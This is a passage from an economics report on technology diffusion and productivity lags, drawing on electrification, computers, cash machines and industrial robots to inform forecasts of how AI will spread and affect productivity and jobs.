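
The first factories to electrify mostly replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. In a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. This was sensible at the time because the owners already had the shafts and knew how to maintain them.

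It also explains that the gains were small because fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of total production costs. Even when factories divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, they typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal, a saving of less than 1 percent of total costs.

The larger gains came from removing the shafts altogether. With a motor on each machine, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the factory without doubling back. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. The rooms were brighter and cleaner, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building.

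In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric motors. Output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The average gain was probably smaller, because Crocker had co-founded a company that sold motors and the reports came from people pleased enough with their results to present them.

Engineers had therefore described most of the advantages by about 1900, but individual motors became the usual method only in the 1920s. Devine gives several reasons. Toolmakers designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their products to individual motors. Cheap electricity from power companies was also rare at first. Factories bought the electricity for 36 percent of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57 percent in 1919, and generated the rest themselves.

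Few manufacturers were willing to scrap working equipment, so power companies found it easier to sell to firms building new plants. The pace of electrification depended partly on how long old factories lasted, not just on how quickly their owners learned about motors.

### Where the gains of the 1920s came from

The economic historian Paul David made electrification a standard precedent for computers in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that electrification had little effect on productivity growth before the early 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened, because factories had to reorganize before they could benefit.

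David and Wright (1999) developed the argument in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. They report that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably common to most of manufacturing.

David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to high wages and electrification together. Industrial wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, because war and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe. Higher wages gave employers more reason to save labour and to keep reliable workers.

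Other research also qualifies the size of the surge and electricity's share of it. Many of these productivity figures come from estimates that John Kendrick published in 1961. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer replaced them with new ones in *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (2019) and found that American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 was lower than economists had thought, though still spread broadly across industries. According to Damron's *Gains from Factory Electrification* (2025), studies that divide growth among its causes attribute between a quarter and half of manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification.

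Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute that reorganization caused a long delay. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at reasonable cost, so factories near a hydroelectric plant had access to cheap power long before others did. Cheap power should have mattered most to industries that already used a lot of power. They therefore tested whether the productivity gap between these industries and others in the same county grew more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant.

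Near a power plant, output per worker in industries with high power needs had gained an extra 4 percent by 1900 over industries with low needs. The extra gain was about 11 percent by 1920 and lasted until 1940. Within about ten years, factories near the plants also used more capital per worker and employed people in a wider variety of occupations.

When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationally, without considering location, they found no significant gain until 1930, which matches the older account. They conclude that the main obstacle was the price and supply of electricity, and that factories with cheap power benefited quickly.

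Their method measures only the difference between industries, so it cannot show how much electricity raised productivity in manufacturing as a whole. Their results do weaken the claim that factory owners needed decades to work out how to use motors.

Damron's records of individual factories in North Carolina point to a larger role for reorganization. The share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10 percent and TFP by about 9 percent relative to mills that did not. Extra machinery and power therefore explain little of the gain in output per worker. Damron attributes most of that gain to better layouts, although the records don't describe layouts directly.

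Mills that ran entirely on electricity were much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water. In other industries, electrified factories produced over 30 percent more per worker than other factories, but Damron found a smaller gain when following the same factories over time. Established factories apparently got less from electricity than factories that could start with a suitable layout.

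A rough calculation suggests that the direct gains from switching to electric motors explain only a small part of the surge. Motors' share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If every factory that switched gained 10 percent, as the cotton mills did, the switch would have raised manufacturing output per hour by about 2.5 percent, but it rose by 72 percent. Factories that already had motors probably learned to get much more out of them, and most of the increase probably had other causes. A forecaster who attributes the whole surge to electricity will expect too much from the next technology.

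Britain also adopted electricity quickly but gained less than the United States. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Yet its manufacturing TFP grew by only 1.9 percent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 percent before 1914. David and Wright suggest that the United States gained more because its managers had more experience of high wages and its high schools supplied more workers who could learn changing routines.

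### Computers and the Solow paradox

In the US government's household surveys, about a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, 37 percent in 1989, 47 percent in 1993 and about half in 1997. The speed of diffusion these figures imply depends heavily on the ceiling, the share of workers who would eventually use one. If the ceiling was all workers, the rise from 1984 to 1997 implies that going from 10 to 90 percent of it would take about 52 years, but if it was 60 percent of workers, about 29 years.

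In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox or the productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 percent a year from 1966 to 1989. Output per hour grew by just 0.83 percent a year between 1988 and 1996, when firms were buying computers rapidly.

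David lists three kinds of explanation. Statisticians may have failed to measure the gains, enthusiasts may have exaggerated them, or the gains may have been real but slow to arrive because firms had to change so much else. He favours the third.

The economist Daniel Sichel offered a simpler answer in 1997: computers were still a small part of the economy. Each kind of capital contributes to output growth by its own growth rate times its share of income. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year and earned 0.9 percent of income, while software grew by about 15 percent and earned 0.7 percent. Together they added 0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.26 percentage points to annual output growth, which is too little to stand out in the statistics even though computers were widely used.

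Growth in output per hour in American business then recovered from about 1.5 percent a year between 1973 and 1995 to about 2.8 percent between 1995 and 2004. Stephen Oliner and Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, applied the same kind of calculation in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). They attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the second half of the 1990s to information technology, counting both firms' growing use of it and faster productivity growth in making computers and chips.

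After 2004, growth in output per hour fell back to about 1.3 percent a year, so the boom raised the level of productivity without permanently raising its growth rate. Nine years of growth at 2.8 percent instead of 1.5 left output per hour about 12 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and computers account for only part of that.

Sichel attributes the weak effect of computers before 1995 to how little computer capital there was, so this explanation doesn't need a delay between buying a computer and benefiting from it. But the calculation assumes that computers earn the same return as any other investment. If firms gained more than that by reorganizing around computers, the extra gain would appear as TFP and would not be attributed to computers.

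### Evidence from firms

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for such extra gains in *Computing Productivity* (2003), using data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers raised their output by about as much as an ordinary investment would. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt think the additional gain came from changes firms made alongside their computers, such as new work processes and new ways of sharing decisions. Some of it may instead come from errors in counting a firm's computers, which distort short comparisons more than long ones.

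Their earlier article, *Beyond Computation* (2000), describes a medical products manufacturer that installed flexible, computer-controlled machines. Its workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping a machine to change products, and they kept that habit. The new machines were flexible enough to be run almost exactly like the old ones, so the company gained little. It eventually moved the new machines to a separate site and staffed it with young workers who had few of the old habits. The case resembles that of factories that used electric motors to turn their old shafts, except that this company had to change people's habits rather than its building.

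### The productivity J-curve

Companies pay for the time spent reorganizing, but official statistics usually don't count the results as output. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows that measured productivity therefore first falls below its true level and later rises above it. A graph of the difference over time looks like the letter J.

Suppose a plant with fifty bakers sells $5 million of bread a year. For two years, five of them stop baking to work out new routines for a computerized ordering system. Annual sales fall to $4.5 million while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. But if the five bakers' work on the routines is worth as much as the $500,000 of bread they would have made each year, the plant's true output is still $5 million a year and its true productivity has not changed.

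In the third year all fifty workers are baking again, and the new routines raise sales to $5.4 million. Measured productivity is 8 percent above where it started. But the plant has also invested $1 million in its routines. If that investment has to earn $250,000 a year to cover interest and the cost of updating the routines, the plant's true inputs have risen by 5 percent, and the true productivity gain is only about 3 percent.

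| | Sales | Measured productivity | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $5.0 million | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $4.5 million | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 | $5.4 million | 108 | 103 |

Weak productivity figures early in a technology's spread could mean either that firms are investing heavily in using it or that it doesn't help much, and the figures alone can't show which. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used stock market values to estimate the hidden investment that went with American firms' computers and software. With that investment counted, the level of total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. The result depends on how much of a firm's market value comes from reorganization rather than from other things, such as market power.

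Jeremy Greenwood and Mehmet Yorukoglu estimated the length of the slow phase in *1974* (1997), named after the year they think the information age began. In their model, machines improve faster from that year on, but firms need skilled workers and time to learn to use each new generation. Productivity growth takes about twenty years to return to its old rate, and the level of productivity takes about forty to catch up with its old trend. Growth did pick up around 1995, close to the date in the model. However, Greenwood and Yorukoglu built the model to explain a slowdown that had already happened, and oil shocks and other causes may also have contributed to that slowdown.

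### Two lags and one curve

New technologies take time to spread after they are invented, and users take time to benefit from them. Electric motors took about 35 years from their first use in factories to supply half of factory power, mainly because electricity was expensive and old plants still worked. Factories then needed new layouts to get the most from the motors. Computers spread through offices in the 1980s, and the firms in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data got most of their gains five or more years after buying them.

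The four-factor formula has only one adoption curve, so the gain arrives on the day a firm starts using the technology. The table adds a five-year delay between use and gain to the earlier example, which has a long-run gain of 5 percent, a κ of 0.30 and adoption starting at 5 percent of its ceiling. The last row also subtracts the cost of reorganization, assuming that firms spend 2.5 times the eventual annual gain when they adopt. This is the same ratio as in the bakery, where $1 million of work brought in an extra $400,000 a year.

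| | TFP gain after 5 years (%) | After 10 years (%) | After 20 years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain arrives with use | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Gain arrives five years after use | 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| The same, less the cost of reorganization | −0.2 | 0.1 | 4.1 |

All three rows use the same adoption curve. After ten years, the forecast is 2.3 percent if firms benefit immediately and close to zero if they have to wait and pay for reorganization. After twenty years, the rows differ by less than half a percentage point.

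Choosing a slower adoption curve does not fully account for the delay. A κ of about 0.17 with no delay also gives a gain of 0.9 percent after ten years, but only 2.9 percent after twenty, compared with 4.1 percent when adoption is fast and the gain comes late. The slower curve also implies much less use of the technology in the meantime. Surveys would soon show higher adoption, and the forecaster might then raise κ and expect the gains too early.

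The opposite mistake is to treat a historical productivity delay as an adoption delay. The forty years between electricity's first power stations and the productivity surge include both adoption and reorganization. A forecaster who assumes that AI will take forty years to spread and then adds time for reorganization counts reorganization twice.

Using one technology's timetable to forecast another's is risky even when the two look alike. David and Wright report that computers provided less than 1 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 18.4 percent in 1992. Electric motors had reached 5 percent of factory power in 1899, and the productivity surge began twenty years later. Computers reached a similar share in 1985, so on the same timetable their surge would have started around 2005. Instead it began around 1995 and was over by 2005. David and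 Wright warned in 1999 against expecting computers to follow the dynamo's curve, since the path depends on private and public decisions not yet made.

### Does software need less rebuilding?

One objection to applying these cases to AI is that software does not need new buildings. A factory owner who wanted a motor on every machine had to buy motors, rewire the plant and often replace the machines. A bakery can start using an AI service the same afternoon on computers it already owns, and the service improves without anyone installing new equipment. Fiszbein and colleagues consider a lack of cheap supply the most important obstacle, and that obstacle is also much smaller for a service that a vendor can sell anywhere with an internet connection.

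The objection is strong for the lag between invention and use, but weaker for the lag between use and gain, because computers also needed little new construction and firms still took years to get the most from them. The medical products manufacturer had to replace its workers' habits. If the bakery uses AI to draft emails but keeps its old ordering routine, it is in much the same position as the Connecticut mill with a motor in the basement. That would fit the gap Johansson and colleagues reported between the many companies that use AI and the few that see measurable results.

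AI differs importantly from both precedents because it can do some of the reorganizing itself. An AI system can write the software that connects a bakery's stock records to its suppliers, and perhaps draft the new routines and train the staff. This could make reorganization much cheaper and faster. It would help less where the delay comes from getting others to agree to a change, such as when a mill must accept responsibility for checking the flour or an inspector must approve the new procedure.

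The second lag will therefore probably vary more between industries than the first. A software company whose work is already digital may benefit within months, while a hospital may take many years. Forecasters can estimate the lag by comparing firms that adopted AI several years ago with similar firms that adopted it recently. If the older adopters have gained much more from the same tools, the lag is real, and forecasts should include its length as a separate number from κ.

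## Cash machines and industrial robots

Electricity and computers changed almost every kind of work, so it is hard to trace their effect on any one job. Cash machines and industrial robots are simpler cases because engineers designed them to take over particular tasks from particular workers. Both spread over decades, and for both, the number of machines was a poor predictor of the number of jobs.

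### Why cash machines did not empty the banks

In 1969 Chemical Bank installed one of the first American cash machines in New York, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The machines spread slowly for the next 25 years and then quickly. David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) puts their number at about 100,000 in 1995 and 400,000 in 2010, and Brookings later counted more than 500,000. If 500,000 was the ceiling, their number rose from 20 to 80 percent of it in fifteen years. That implies a κ of about 0.18 and a 10-to-90 time of about 24 years, a little faster than electric motors in factories but much slower than the slow path in Levy Yeyati's model of AI.

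American banks employed about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010, according to Autor, although many people had expected cash machines to replace tellers entirely. Experts in a 1973 New York Times article, cited by the banking software company MX, thought the machines would replace up to 75 percent. The labour force grew by more than 40 percent from 1980 to 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of it.

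The economist James Bessen gave the best-known explanation. Cash machines took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen (2015) reports in *Toil and Technology* that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them to compete for customers, so the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling financial services, especially to small businesses.

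In Bessen's figures, the number of urban bank branches rose 43 percent between 1988 and 2004, while the average number of tellers in each fell from 20 to 13. Urban branches together therefore employed about 7 percent fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988 (1.43 × 13/20 ≈ 0.93). The number of branches would have had to grow by 54 percent to keep the total constant. The national total held up slightly better, but Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, notes that Bessen assembled the series from scattered sources, so small movements in it may not mean much.

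Bessen's other, much more extreme example is the power loom. In the nineteenth century it eliminated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. This required mills to sell more than fifty times as much cloth, through growth in both the population and cloth output per head of population.

### Other reasons to open branches

Banks had reasons unrelated to cash machines for opening branches. Many American states had long restricted branching, and some had allowed a bank only one office. States relaxed these rules from the 1970s onwards, and a 1994 federal law let banks open branches across state lines. The US population also grew by about 20 percent between 1988 and 2004.

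The effect of cash machines on jobs depends on how many of the new branches would have opened without the machines. The table assumes that without them every branch would still have had 20 tellers.

| Share of branch growth due to cash machines | Teller jobs without machines (1988 = 100) | Actual jobs | Effect of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 93 | −7% |
| Half | 121.5 | 93 | −23% |
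| None | 143 | 93 | −35% |

A stable number of tellers is compatible with any of these rows. Bessen's mechanism probably accounts for some of the growth in branches, since a bank with new permission to expand will open more of them if each one costs less. The assumption of 20 tellers per branch is also doubtful, because a bank opening its fifth branch in a town may have built a small one even without machines. In that case, the machines eliminated fewer jobs per branch than the fall from 20 to 13 suggests.

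### When the jobs did go

Teller employment began to fall around the time Bessen published the argument. The blog econlife (2015) was already reporting fewer branches and tellers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 350,000 tellers in 2023, more than a third fewer than in 2010.

The main cause of the fall in teller jobs was probably online and mobile banking, not cash machines. According to Brookings, a 2003 law helped make it possible to deposit cheques with a phone. A cash machine in a branch lobby saves tellers' time, but customers still come to the branch, where staff can offer them loans. Customers who deposit cheques with their phones may not come at all, which gives the bank less reason to open another branch. Brookings also found slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, so the early part of the fall must have come from fewer tellers in each branch.

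A forecaster who looked only at cash machines would have been wrong about jobs in both periods, and in opposite directions.

| | 1988 to 2004, urban branches | 2010 to 2023, all tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machines in use | Rose several-fold | Changed fairly little |
| Forecast from machines alone | 35% fewer tellers | Little change |
| What happened | About 7% fewer | About 36% fewer |

The forecast in the first column uses the correct fall in tellers per branch but fails because it holds the number of branches fixed. The forecast in the second column fails because a different technology had taken over the same task. The effect on jobs therefore depends on the spread of banking without tellers, which a diffusion curve for cash machines does not measure.

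Teller employment fell gradually after 2010, by about 3.5 percent a year. In the earlier estimate for routine jobs, roughly 5 percent of workers retire or change occupation each year, so banks could have made most of the cuts by not replacing tellers who left.

### Five million robots

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in a New Jersey car plant in 1961. An industrial robot is usually defined as a programmable arm that moves in at least three directions and can do more than one job. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the standard figures. In the table, the figures for the world stock up to 2010 come from IFR (2016), the 2020 figure from *Double-digit growth forecast for 2021*, and the latest from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

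| Year | Robots in use worldwide | Average growth since the previous row (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 3,000 | |
| 1983 | 66,000 | 36 |
| 1990 | 454,000 | 32 |
| 2000 | 750,000 | 5 |
| 2010 | 1,059,000 | 4 |
| 2020 | About 3 million | 11 |
| 2025 | 5 million | 11 |

Under a logistic curve, the percentage growth of the stock can only fall over time. For robots it fell for decades and then roughly tripled. A logistic fitted in 2010 to pass exactly through the stocks of 1990, 2000 and 2010 would have had a κ of 0.08 and a ceiling of 1.59 million robots. The real stock passed that ceiling in 2015. For 2025 the curve gives 1.4 million, less than a third of the actual number.

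The curve failed mainly because of China, where yearly installations rose from about 15,000 in 2010 to 354,000 in 2025, partly because the federation began counting Chinese makers. Installations in the rest of the world a little more than doubled. A single S-curve for the world therefore combined countries that had been buying robots for decades with countries that had barely started.

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) estimates the stock of industrial robots from sales, assuming that a robot lasts 12 years. IFR's *Executive Summary* (2013) mentions a pilot study that found a life of up to 15 years, which would have raised the estimate for 2012 from 1.24 million robots to 1.5 million.

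Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, is even more sensitive to how statisticians count. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China's density at 470 in 2023, third in the world. A year later, IFR switched to updated Chinese employment data and put the 2024 density at 166, which ranked 22nd. Since that was a 17 percent rise from 2023, the 2023 density on the new basis was about 142, less than a third of the published 470. The drop came entirely from the new estimate of manufacturing employment, which was about three times the old one.

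IFR (2026) reports a world average robot density of 152 in its latest figures, with South Korea at 1,066, Singapore at 873 and Germany at 469. The trade magazine Interempresas (2026), in *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur, Singapur y Alemania*, also gives figures of 452 for Japan, 323 for the United States and 193 for China.

A few countries and industries buy most industrial robots. China installed 59 percent of the world's new robots in 2025, and together with the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany it installed about 80 percent. Car makers owned 38 percent of the world stock in 2015 and electronics makers 20 percent. The order has since changed in China, where electronics firms installed 96,400 robots in 2025, car makers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

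Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Automation and the Workforce*, used a large government survey covering 2016 to 2018 and found that about 2 percent of American firms used robots. Because those firms were large, they employed about 16 percent of workers, though most of those workers would never have used a robot themselves.

### Two studies of robots and jobs

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007 to see whether those that added more robots per hour worked also had faster productivity growth. An industry might buy robots because it is already doing well, so the paper also used a measure that predates most of the robots, the share of each industry's hours in 1980 spent on jobs that robots could later do.

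They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, roughly 15 percent of the total in those countries. Prices of the industries' products fell. Robots had no significant effect on total hours worked, though they reduced low-skilled workers' share of those hours.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets in the United States by their exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. If a tenth of an area's workers were in an industry that added eight robots per thousand workers, that industry contributed 0.8 to the area's exposure. To avoid counting robots that American firms bought for local reasons, they used the number of robots that the same industries had added in five European countries.

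An area with one more robot per thousand workers than another had an employment rate 0.39 percentage points lower and wages 0.77 percent lower. Gains elsewhere offset some of this loss, because cheaper cars benefit buyers everywhere. After allowing for trade between areas, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages nationally by 0.42 percent and the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot. The country added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period.

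The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons measure different effects. When a car plant replaces welders with robots, its former workers spend less in local shops, which then cut jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of places includes those lost shop jobs, but Graetz and Michaels' comparison of industries does not. A robot-using industry can also cut its prices and take sales from competitors abroad, which protects its own workers and appears in the industry comparison as stable employment.

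*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a method close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's and found that German manufacturing lost jobs to robots while services gained about as many. German firms often moved existing employees to new tasks. The American result therefore seems to depend partly on how American employers and workers adjust, so the estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot is not a reliable basis for forecasts about another country, let alone another technology.

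The 2017 working version of *Robots and Jobs* also multiplies a careful estimate by someone else's adoption curve. Acemoglu and Restrepo took an aggressive Boston Consulting Group scenario in which the world's robot stock would quadruple between 2015 and 2025. They calculated that this would mean 5.25 more robots per thousand American workers and an employment rate 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points lower.

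The world stock tripled, which is not far from the scenario, but US density rose only from 176 to 323 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. With about 12.5 million such employees, that adds some 180,000 robots, or 1.2 per thousand workers across the economy. This is less than a quarter of the number the scenario assumed for the US, and most of the rest went to China. If each additional robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 points, the rate would fall by about 0.24 points.

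### How the federation's forecasts did

The federation forecasts installations about three years ahead every autumn. The table compares five of these forecasts with what happened. The forecasts come from the 2013 summary, Tobe's *IFR predicts 15% industrial robot growth through 2018* (2015), IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION and the federation's 2019 release. The outcomes come from later federation reports, including Bauer's *Foreword* (2018) and IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2023 Industrial Robots* (2023).

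| Forecast made in | For | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2016 | 191,800 | About 293,000 | −35% |
| 2015 | 2018 | About 400,000 | 422,000 | −5% |
| 2016 | 2019 | 414,000 | About 373,000 | +11% |
| 2018 | 2021 | About 630,000 | 526,000 | +20% |
| 2019 | 2022 | 584,000 | 553,000 | +6% |

The average error, ignoring its direction, is about 15 percent. Repeating the latest known year would have given an average error of about 36 percent, always on the low side. The largest error in the forecasts was an underestimate, even though the federation's data come from robot makers, as ASME's *Robots Grow in Numbers* points out, and sellers might be expected to be too optimistic.

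China and South Korea accounted for about 70 percent of the 2013 forecast's shortfall. The forecast had China buying 38,000 robots in 2016 and South Korea 19,500, but they bought about 87,000 and 41,400, according to the International Federation of Robotics' 2017 release. Part of the gap for China arose because the 2013 figures left out Chinese robot makers, who supplied around 27,000 of the 87,000.

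More recent forecasts have again been too high. IFR's *Foreword* (2023) predicted 718,000 installations for 2026, but the federation now expects 655,000. It currently forecasts 806,000 for 2029. Given the average past error, the actual number could easily be anywhere from about 690,000 to 930,000.

Forecasts of the stock look much better. In 2017 the federation predicted 3,053,000 robots in use by 2020, and the actual number was about 3 million. But more than half of those robots were already in factories when it made the forecast. Job losses in a given year depend on new adoption in that year, as in the displacement-flow formula. A forecaster who predicts stocks well may therefore still predict the number and timing of job losses poorly.

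The federation also overestimated how quickly collaborative robots, which are light enough to work beside people without a cage, would spread. In 2016 it expected them to have a breakthrough by 2019, but in 2018 they made up just over 3 percent of installations.

### What held robots back

The robot itself is only about a third of the cost of a working system. The robots that factories bought in 2018 cost $16.5 billion, or about $39,000 each. With software, grippers, other equipment and engineering, the total was about $50 billion, or $118,000 each. If a plant pays $120,000 for a robot system that loads trays and saves half of one baker's $48,000 salary, the system pays for itself in five years. If the robot's price halved, the system would still cost $100,000 and take a little over four years to pay for itself.

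Robots, like vision systems, have a minimum viable scale. The 2013 summary mentions a growing number of customers who each order very few robots. The 2017 release adds that many industries lack their own production engineers, so a small firm has to hire outsiders every time its product changes.

Robot adoption also depends on how much tasks vary. A car body needs thousands of welds in exactly the same places, and a robot can repeat them for years. Few other factories have work like that. In 2015 the American car industry had 1,218 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with 93 in the rest of American manufacturing.

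Each of these obstacles can be represented in a forecast as a slower speed, a lower ceiling or a later start, and the choice greatly affects the result. High integration costs delay the start for a single firm, but across firms of different sizes they spread out the starting dates and so lower the speed, κ. If engineering never gets cheaper, the smallest firms never buy robots, and the ceiling falls. Task variety lowers the ceiling as long as robots can handle only identical parts. Once robots can handle varied parts, it has only delayed the start in the affected industries.

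The table shows three hypothetical industries in which 2 percent of firms use robots today.

| | Ceiling (% of firms) | κ | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow speed | 50 | 0.10 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 12% |
| Low ceiling | 4 | 0.30 | 3.3% | 3.8% | 4% |
| Late start | 50 | 0.30 | 7.9% | 23% | 47% |

After five years, adoption still looks almost the same in the slow industry and the one with a low ceiling, though it later differs threefold. The late starter can be identified sooner, but only with yearly adoption data.

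Comparing countries can help distinguish a low ceiling on adoption from slow adoption. In 2015, car makers in Japan, South Korea, the United States and Germany all had between 1,147 and 1,276 robots per 10,000 employees, which looks like a common ceiling. Outside car making, South Korea had 411 per 10,000 and the United States had 93. Since American firms could buy the same robots, the gap must come from something other than a limit on what robots could do, such as South Korea's large electronics industry and slower adoption by American firms.

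South Korean car makers passed even the apparent ceiling in car making, and the federation's figure for them had risen to 2,867 by 2021. The federation now expects AI and machine vision to widen the range of work robots can do and make them easier to program. If that happens, the ceiling would rise, engineering costs would fall, and the curves that have fitted robot adoption so far would again be too low.

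## Diffusion speeds measured across many technologies

Electric motors, office computers, cash machines and industrial robots spread at very different speeds, so a forecast based on only one of them depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks. Several studies compare dozens or even hundreds of technologies. Most of these studies measure something other than the speed parameter κ, so forecasters need to be careful when using their headline figures.

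### How long technologies take to arrive

The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. Records of first use are rare, so Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, inferred the date from how use grew afterwards. In their model, a technology arrives as a series of improved versions, and the first few increase its use much more than later ones. The logarithm of a country's use in year t therefore includes the term β · ln(t − T), where T is the year the country started using the technology.

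This term adds β/(t − T) to growth each year. If β is 1, the term adds 10 percent a year in a country that started ten years ago and 2 percent in one that started fifty years ago. So, after allowing for income, a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, the method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years.

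Comin and Hobijn applied the method to 15 technologies in 166 countries. They kept 836 of 1,278 estimates, and most of the estimates that they dropped had placed adoption more than ten years before the invention. The average adoption lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The version published in 2010 put the average at 45. The lag was on average 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950.

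Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and found an average lag of 42 years. Averages for individual technologies ranged from 130 years for mechanical cotton spindles to 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. On their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 typically took 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 to reach the rest. For one invented in 1980, the lags were about 11 and 14 years.

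The data may exaggerate this acceleration. Comin and Hobijn's records end in 2003, and they used only series with more than ten yearly observations. The internet estimates therefore include only countries whose records began by 1993, ten years after the date Comin and Mestieri give for the internet's invention. Leaving out countries that started later shortens the average lag for the internet, but not for railways, which were invented in 1825.

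Some newer technologies also arrive slowly. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 update by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo from the World Intellectual Property Organization, added mobile networks and green technologies. The average lag across 31 technologies was 41 years, including 2 years for 4G mobile networks, 23 for wind power and 56 for solar power.

Each of these lags ends when a country begins to use the technology, and κ describes how the technology spreads after that. An average lag of 42 years therefore does not imply that AI will need 42 years to spread through American offices, which already use it.

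### How deeply countries use what they have

Comin and Mestieri also estimated how intensively each country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to Western countries and after allowing for income. The average country's intensity of use was 47 percent of the Western level. Intensity diverged for newer technologies even as adoption lags converged. Outside the West, relative intensity fell by about 0.5 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, so it was roughly 40 percent lower for a technology invented a century later.

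In their model, changes in lags and intensity together widened the income gap between Western and other countries by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual factor of 3.9. Much of the widening in the model came from differences in arrival dates in the nineteenth century and from differences in intensity in the twentieth. A forecaster who tracks only the share of countries or firms that have started using AI could therefore miss most of the difference in gains.

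Fink and colleagues found the opposite trend for mobile networks, with intensity in developing economies at 110 percent of the advanced-economy level for 2G and 135 percent for 4G. But their data for these networks measure how many people a signal reaches, whether or not those people own a phone, which is closer to exposure than to adoption.

### Differences within one country

Diffusion speeds also vary within a country. Griliches found that Iowa farmers started planting hybrid corn earlier than Alabama farmers and also went from 10 to 90 percent adoption faster. Even if hybrid corn were the right model for another farm technology, a forecaster would still have to choose which state's speed to use.

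Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, used job advertisements to track the spread of 1,286 technologies across American cities. To identify the technologies, they searched patents for two-word phrases that were not in common use before 1970, kept those in frequently cited patents, and used the layout of Wikipedia pages to separate technologies from new problems and management terms. They measured diffusion from each technology's "emergence year", when the number of patents mentioning it begins a sustained rise. They found 51 million advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the technologies.

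Jobs related to a new technology cluster in a few cities at first and spread out slowly. Kalyani and colleagues estimated that these jobs would take 82 years to spread evenly, based on comparing older technologies with newer ones, or 54 years, based on following the same technologies over time. Both estimates come from extending a straight line far beyond the data, which show concentration falling by about a third in the first thirty years.

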